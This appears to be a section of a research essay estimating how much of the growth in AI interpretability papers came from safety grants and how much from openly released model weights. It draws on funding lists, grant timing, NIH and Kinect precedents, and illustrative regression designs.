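General support is harder to divide by topic. The list links Redwood Research with AI control, which means keeping an AI system safe even if it has harmful goals, but Redwood also produced *Interpretability in the Wild* in 2022. The list reports $20.1 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood in 2021 and 2022. If a tenth of that paid for interpretability, that tenth alone would be twice the list's total for the topic. Fellowships are also hard to divide, because the list puts programmes that train researchers under field-building, its largest category, with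 $326.1 million.

These revised gaps are also unreliable, because they correct the funding for only one topic, and other topics must have missing grants too. The list has 79 entries, while another public database has over 4,500, although some of those are for causes such as animal welfare. The list also counts very different kinds of spending as grants. Its $96.7 million for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, includes the entire five-year budget of Canada's AI safety institute. Large institutional budgets like this raise the average funding per paper and make interpretability look underfunded by comparison.

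### Who paid for the papers

Grants labelled as interpretability did not pay for most of the research. The arXiv query found 1,223 preprints from 2020 to 2025. Dividing $1.04 million among them gives $850 each, which would cover a student's living costs for about four days at the rate OpenAI's fellowship pays. Even the larger total of $9.6 million, which includes some grants that run beyond 2025, gives only $7,900 each, or five to six weeks.

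Universities, general research grants and companies must have paid for much of the rest. The list leaves out company salaries, which are probably substantial. Excluding Anthropic, the interpretability organisations in the September 2025 staff count had 82 full-time equivalents. At $150,000 a year each, the value of one OpenAI student fellowship, they would cost $12.3 million a year. Some of these staff are paid from grants, so this sum can't be added directly to the others, but one year's cost is about twelve times the list's total for interpretability.

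The grant total also excludes investors' money, such as the $50 million that the start-up Goodfire raised in one round. The list's author records such investments separately because investors expect a return. That makes sense in an account of charitable giving, but for a researcher choosing a topic, a job at a start-up is as much of an incentive as a grant.

A topic can also grow quickly without earmarked safety grants. The same list contains none for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which spread quickly. AI companies needed the method for their products, and researchers had commercial reasons to study it. Interpretability has had less obvious commercial value, so grants may still have contributed to its growth.

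### Grant dates and the growth in papers

Grant recipients usually have to hire people, run experiments and write up the results before they can publish a paper. If this takes one to two years from the award, each programme's first papers should have appeared in the periods below. The award dates for OpenAI and for Open Philanthropy's 2025 call are estimates from the timetables the funders gave applicants.

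| Programme | Awards | Expected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | April 2022 | April 2023 to April 2024 |
| NSF, first round | October 2023 | October 2024 to October 2025 |
| OpenAI Fast Grants | March 2024 | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Spring to summer 2025 | Spring 2026 to summer 2027 |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | February 2027 to February 2028 |
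| Schmidt Sciences | After May 2026 | From mid-2027 |

The arXiv count doubled in 2024 and rose even faster in 2025. The last three programmes could not have funded this growth because their grants came too late. None of the six can explain why the count doubled from 2020 to 2021, before Open Philanthropy had made its first awards under the 2021 call.

The earlier programmes fit the dates better, but they were too small to account for the growth directly. The annual count rose by 176 preprints between 2022 and 2024. To explain that rise, the five named interpretability recipients from the 2021 call would each have had to publish about 35 more preprints a year. OpenAI's $10 million could have paid for at most 100 grants, since the smallest was $100,000. Even if all 100 had gone to interpretability, each would have had to produce four additional preprints in 2025 to explain that year's rise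 of 400.

Programmes can also affect people they never fund. Someone may start a project to strengthen an application, then finish it even though the funder rejects the application. Students supported by a grant may stay in the field after it ends, and other groups may use tools or teaching materials that it paid for. These effects can begin before the awards or last long after them, so an analysis that assumes a lag of one to two years would miss part of the response.

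The order of grants and papers also can't show which influenced the other. For example, Open Philanthropy supported Bau's research at Northeastern in April 2022 and awarded further grants in November 2022, September 2023 and 2024. Papers would follow grants whether the money allowed his group to do more or the funder kept supporting a group that was already productive.

Funders and researchers may also have reacted to the same events, such as the release of ChatGPT, which preceded the NSF and OpenAI programmes. Because a new programme starts almost every year, a rise in papers will nearly always come one to two years after one of them, even if the grants made no difference.

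By 2025 Open Philanthropy was responding to the field as well as trying to shape it. It described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way of finding features and asked for proposals that went beyond them. If researchers switch methods to win these grants, the grants will change what interpretability papers are about, but may not change how many are written.

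## Separating the effect of incentives from that of available models

Grants and downloadable models could each have caused much of the growth in interpretability papers. Separating their effects means estimating how many papers would exist if researchers had the same models but no grants, fellowships or jobs in the field, and how many would exist if they had the same incentives but no weights to download. Nobody can observe either situation, so the estimates have to come from comparing researchers or topics that one of the causes affected with others that it didn't.

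### Too many causes in two years

A chart of papers per year can't separate the causes of growth, because ChatGPT, three generations of Llama, the NSF and OpenAI grant programmes and *Towards Monosemanticity* all arrived within about a year and a half. Papers prompted by any of these could appear in the same year, and AI tools then made papers easier to write.

The arXiv query provides six yearly counts, from 2020 to 2025. Several of the five causes began in the same year, so their effects can't be separated using yearly counts. Even if each cause had begun in a different year, a regression with a starting level and five effects would fit the six counts perfectly, whether or not any of the causes had an effect.

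### Grants that work only with weights

The two causes may also depend on each other. In this invented example, the same researchers write a different number of papers in each of four situations:

| | No grants | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10 | 12 |
| Weights | 20 | 40 |

Grants add only two papers when model weights are unavailable, because researchers have little to spend the money on, but 20 when weights are available. Weights add 10 papers without grants and 28 with them.

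With both grants and weights available, half of the 40 papers would not exist without grants, and 70% would not exist without weights. These shares total more than 100% because many of the papers needed both, so there is no single correct percentage of the growth to attribute to grants. One convention is to average the effect of each cause over the two orders in which they could have arrived. This attributes (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 of the 30 additional papers to grants and (10 + 28) / 2 = 19 to weights, but other conventions would split them differently.

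Practical decisions may not require a split. A funder in 2026 can assume that open models exist, so it needs to know the effect of grants when weights are available, which is 20 papers here. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the effect of weights given existing grants.

Economists have estimated effects like these in other sciences. The main counts of interpretability research (the tracker, the arXiv query and the keyword counts) do not estimate them, because they report totals and trends without a comparison group. A causal study of interpretability may exist.

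### Applicants near the funding line

Many funders rank their applications and fund the best until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are usually about equally strong, so if those just above it go on to write more interpretability papers, the grant is the likely reason.

Comparing applicants just above and below a funding line requires a funder that scores many applications and keeps the scores. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had only five named recipients in interpretability, so a study of applicants near its funding line might include fewer than ten people. Rejected applicants may also get money from another funder, and the comparison would then measure the benefit of one grant over another.

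A less obvious problem is that losing applicants had to plan an interpretability project to apply. If they carry it out anyway, the call has changed what they work on, but comparing them with the winners won't show this because both groups have changed in the same way.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used a version of this design to study the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues targeted calls that set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers explains in the online appendix that committees judge proposals by scientific field but the money is budgeted by disease, so two equally good proposals can have different chances of being funded. He used these differences to estimate the effect of winning, with data on 4,949 applications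 to targeted calls and 29,488 to open competitions.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. If interpretability grants work the same way, the effect of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards on their recipients should be disappearing by 2026 or 2027.

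### The price of a change of topic

Myers also studied who applied to the targeted calls. He measured how similar each call was to the earlier work of roughly 140,000 scientists, using an algorithm that gives shared topics more weight when they are rare. This produced 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800.

A call's similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the chance of applying much more than money did. In the Myers robustness checks that put both on a common scale, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised that chance three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in funding. Scientists whose work was closest to a call were especially likely to apply. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about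 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers used these decisions to infer how much money it would take to make scientists change direction. They would want about four times as much expected funding to take on a project one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work. That is a small change. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. Myers estimates that a 30% change in direction would take about $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

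These prices depend on a model of how scientists weigh the pros and cons of applying, since no one was offered $4 million to change topic. But the pattern suggests that an interpretability grant will mostly attract people who already do similar work. If many of them would have written the same papers anyway, the grant will lead to far fewer additional papers than the number that acknowledge the funder.

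Changing topic is probably cheaper in machine learning than in biomedical science. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas GPT-2 small runs on a laptop. NIH staff also told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding, so the calls tend to cover subjects that scientists have avoided. Interpretability, by contrast, was already growing when most of its grant programmes began.

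Doctoral students may cost even less to attract, because they have little earlier work to abandon. The NIH results don't show whether this is true, because Myers studied scientists who had already published.

### Before and after a model release

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a similar group that it didn't. For the release of an open-weight model, the affected group could be papers on the internals of language models, which need weights. The comparison group could be papers that only prompt the models. With invented numbers:

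| | Before the release | After the release | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on internals | 40 | 120 | 3-fold |
| Papers that only prompt | 100 | 200 | 2-fold |

If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, there would have been 80 papers on internals after the release instead of 120. The release therefore added 40 papers, or 50%:

(120 / 40) / (200 / 100) = 1.5.

Comparing differences instead of ratios gives (120 − 40) − (200 − 100) = −20, which would imply that the release prevented 20 papers. Ratios make more sense here because a growing conference or a wave of public interest tends to multiply the number of papers on each topic by a similar factor, rather than add the same number to each.

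A count regression extends this calculation to many research groups and years, and can include grants:

E[Y<sub>it</sub>] = exp(a<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>t</sub> + b W<sub>it</sub> + g G<sub>it</sub> + h W<sub>it</sub> G<sub>it</sub>).

- Y<sub>it</sub> is the number of papers that research group i publishes in year t, and E[Y<sub>it</sub>] is its expected value.
- a<sub>i</sub> stands for the group's usual level of output.
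- c<sub>t</sub> stands for whatever affects all groups in year t, such as larger conferences.
- W<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the group's research needs weights and a suitable model is available that year, and 0 otherwise.
- G<sub>it</sub> is 1 if the group has a grant that year, and 0 otherwise.
- b, g and h are the effects to estimate.

Weights alone multiply the expected number of papers by exp(b), and a grant alone multiplies it by exp(g). Having both multiplies it by exp(b), exp(g) and a further factor, exp(h). In the earlier example of 10, 20, 12 and 40 papers, exp(b) = 2 and exp(g) = 1.2. Without exp(h), a group with both would be expected to produce 10 × 2 × 1.2 = 24 papers, so exp(h) = 40 / 24 ≈ 1.67.

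The regression doesn't correct for how funders choose grant recipients. If they choose groups that were about to publish more anyway, the estimated effect of the grant will include that growth. A study could reduce this bias by including only applicants near the funding cutoff.

The estimated effect of releasing weights depends on the comparison group, which is studies that only prompt models. These studies also became easier when companies began to sell access to capable chat models. If their number would have grown 1.5-fold instead of twofold without this access, then the release of weights doubled the number of papers on internals (3 / 1.5 = 2), and the estimate of 50% is too low.

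Researchers who switch from one group to the other cause the opposite error. Suppose that without the release there would have been 80 papers on internals and 200 that only prompt, and that the release made researchers move 20 papers from the second group to the first. The counts would be 100 and 180, and the estimated effect would be

(100 / 40) / (180 / 100) ≈ 1.39.

This is an increase of 39%, although papers on internals rose by only 25% and the total didn't change. A study that follows individual researchers could detect such moves.

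### Access to engineered mice

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studies a case that resembles the release of model weights. Biologists use genetically engineered mice to study particular genes and diseases, but intellectual property restrictions made some of these mice costly for academics. In the late 1990s the NIH signed agreements that made access to certain mice cheaper.

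Mice not covered by the agreements served as the comparison group. Murray and colleagues linked each mouse to the paper behind it and measured how much later research used the mouse before and after the change. Research on the newly accessible mice increased significantly relative to the comparison group. Most of the increase came from scientists exploring a wider range of subjects, and the agreements also brought in new researchers.

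An equivalent study of interpretability would follow models instead of topics. It would compare papers on a model before and after its developer released the weights, using papers on similar models that stayed closed as a control. The excitement after ChatGPT would have affected research on both kinds of model, so the effect of general interest in language models would largely cancel out.

Most open-weight models are open from their first day, so there is no earlier period to measure. When a company releases a previously closed model, it may do so because the model is no longer its best, and interest in it may already be falling. Researchers may also switch from one open model to another. If 50 groups switch from Pythia to Llama, papers on Llama increase but interpretability research as a whole doesn't.

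Murray and colleagues also found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. We can't infer from this whether AI companies would keep building open models, because a company's reasons for training a model differ from a laboratory's reasons for engineering a mouse.

### The Kinect sensor

Research tools such as TransformerLens have a closer precedent in the Kinect, a motion sensor Microsoft launched for its Xbox games console in November 2010. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) studied the Kinect's effect on computer science and electrical engineering.

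Before the Kinect, a researcher who wanted a computer to track movement in three dimensions had to write specialised software, and a suitable camera could cost $10,000 to $20,000. The Kinect cost $150 and did much of the processing itself. A week after the launch, a Spanish student published software that let it work with other devices. Microsoft had not designed the sensor for researchers and at first opposed attempts to hack it, so its release was unlikely to be a response to growing interest in motion-sensing research.

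Furman and Teodoridis compared publications from 2007–2010 with those from 2011–2014. They looked separately at insiders, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and outsiders, who started afterwards. They matched each group to researchers who didn't work on motion sensing but had similar output and numbers of co-authors before the launch. Their regression, like the one above, has a term for each researcher and a term for each year.

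| Papers per researcher per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Researchers matched to insiders | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Outsiders | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Researchers matched to outsiders | 1.09 | 1.02 |

For outsiders, the simple ratio is (1.68 / 1.07) / (1.02 / 1.09) ≈ 1.68, a 68% increase. The regression gives a similar increase, 65%. The increase for insiders was 9%. When Furman and Teodoridis left out the outsiders' papers on motion sensing, outsiders still published 36% more.

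The 65% probably overstates the Kinect's effect, because whether a researcher counts as an outsider depends on what they did after the launch. People who start publishing in a new area are likely to have growing laboratories or new students, and they might have published more even without the sensor. Leaving out the motion-sensing papers doesn't remove this problem, because a growing laboratory publishes more on every subject. The 9% for insiders is more reliable, since their earlier papers determined who belonged to the group.

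The timing is evidence of some effect. The gap between the outsiders and their comparison group was close to zero before 2010 and widened immediately afterwards. Matching on earlier output almost guarantees a small gap before 2010, but Furman and Teodoridis report that the trends were also parallel in the unmatched data.

New authors provide separate evidence. About 1% of people who first appeared in the database between 2007 and 2010 had a motion-sensing paper in their first year. By 2014 this had risen to 2.5%. The number of newcomers with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1,502 in 2010 to 2,985 in 2014, while the number of newcomers in other areas fell. This comparison doesn't depend on how Furman and Teodoridis defined outsiders, but interest in motion sensing could have grown for other reasons.

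If interpretability tools have had similar effects, most of the growth should come from people who had not worked on model internals before. A study could test this by comparing papers on models that a tool supports with papers on similar models that it doesn't. However, developers build tools for models that researchers already want to use. Gemma Scope also came from a company with an interpretability team, so unlike the Kinect, it was a result of the field's growth as well as a possible cause.

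### Language models and image models

Researchers could download capable image classifiers years before they could download capable chat models. Papers on the internals of image models can therefore serve as a comparison group for papers on language models. If the release of chat model weights drove the growth, interpretability papers should have increased faster for language models than for image models after 2023. Grants and conference tracks that reward interpretability in general should have increased both kinds of paper.

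The main weakness is that interest in language models rose for many other reasons, so a study should compare interpretability's share of papers within each subject as well as the number of papers. Suppose that interpretability papers grew fourfold for language models and twofold for image models, while all papers on language models grew fivefold and all papers on image models twofold. Judged by counts alone, the new models would seem to have had a large effect, even though interpretability's share of language research fell and its share of image research stayed the same.

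Safety funders also care more about language models than about image classifiers, so their grants would affect the two groups differently. An increase in papers on language models could then come from grants, whose effect the comparison was meant to cancel out. The groups have also become harder to separate because many recent models accept both images and text.

The weights of BERT and GPT-2 were public by 2019, so the comparison can estimate the effect of more capable open models but not the effect of having any public weights at all. Estimating the second effect would require a study that starts before 2018, when interpretability papers on language models were still rare.

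### Old methods with a new motive

Some of the apparent growth may come from researchers who keep doing the same work but begin to describe it as safety research. Incentives did not produce this research, because the researchers would have done it anyway, but a grant may have led them to relabel it.

To detect relabelling, a study could classify each paper's methods and its stated motive separately. The number of papers that both use a method and give safety as their motive is

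number of papers using the method × fraction that give safety as the motive.

Suppose researchers published 100 probing papers in 2021, of which 10% mentioned safety as a motive, and 200 in 2025, of which 40% did. The number of safety papers would rise eightfold, from 10 to 80, because the number of probing papers doubled and the share mentioning safety quadrupled. On a logarithmic scale, only a third of the growth would come from more research.

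The comparison group is earlier papers that used the same methods or, preferably, earlier papers by the same authors. If an author's experiments stay the same while the first sentence of their abstracts shifts from linguistics to deceptive AI, relabelling is a likely explanation.

Classifying the methods is difficult. Furman and Teodoridis used a topic model, which sorts papers into topics by finding words that tend to appear together in abstracts. They did not rely on authors' keywords, partly because authors can choose them strategically. A study of interpretability would have to remove the sentences about motive before applying such a model, or a paper with a new introduction could seem to have a new topic. The methods section would be a better source than the abstract.

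A change of motive can also change the research itself. Someone who starts to worry about deceptive models may use the same probe but test it on different statements. A classifier that recognises only "probing" would count this as relabelling, even though the research has become more useful for safety. The study would need to record which model and behaviour each paper examines, as well as its technique.

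Finding that labels changed also wouldn't show why. If grants caused the change, it should be largest among researchers who applied for safety grants and should begin around the time they applied. If the cause was that safety became more prominent after ChatGPT, researchers who never applied should have changed their descriptions too. Testing this would require funders to share their lists of applicants, because published papers don't mention rejected grant applications.

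### Acknowledgements as a bound

There are no studies of this kind, but affiliations and acknowledgements can put an upper limit on one part of the incentive effect. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that about 16% of the 2026 safety papers checked (150 of 954) had a tie to a listed safety organisation or funder. Even if none of these papers would exist without that tie, the listed bodies would be directly responsible for only that share.

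The direct effect is probably smaller than 16%, because some of the people with ties would have written the same paper on a university salary or a general research grant. If that is true of half of the 150 papers, the direct effect falls to about 8%. The search also missed some ties, so 16% is an upper limit only for the effect of the ties it found.

Incentives can influence authors who have no tie to a safety organisation, so counting authors with such ties does not put an upper limit on the total effect of incentives. Those without ties may include a student who writes an interpretability paper to get a job at Anthropic but has not yet joined a safety organisation, a rejected applicant who finishes the project anyway, or an author attracted by a new conference track.

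Such indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct one. If each of the 150 tied papers had led to one more paper by people without a tie, the listed bodies would be responsible for up to 300 of the 954 papers, or 31%. Government grants from bodies outside the list would add to this.

The percentages also cover all safety research. Interpretability could have more ties than average because several safety organisations specialise in it, or fewer because many university groups already worked on it.

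A similar limit for open weights would be much less informative. Outside the AI companies, nearly every paper on the internals of a large language model uses weights that someone else released, so the limit would be close to 100%. But if Meta had never released Llama, many researchers would have studied GPT-2 or Pythia instead. The number of papers that use a model is therefore a poor guide to how many were written because it was released.
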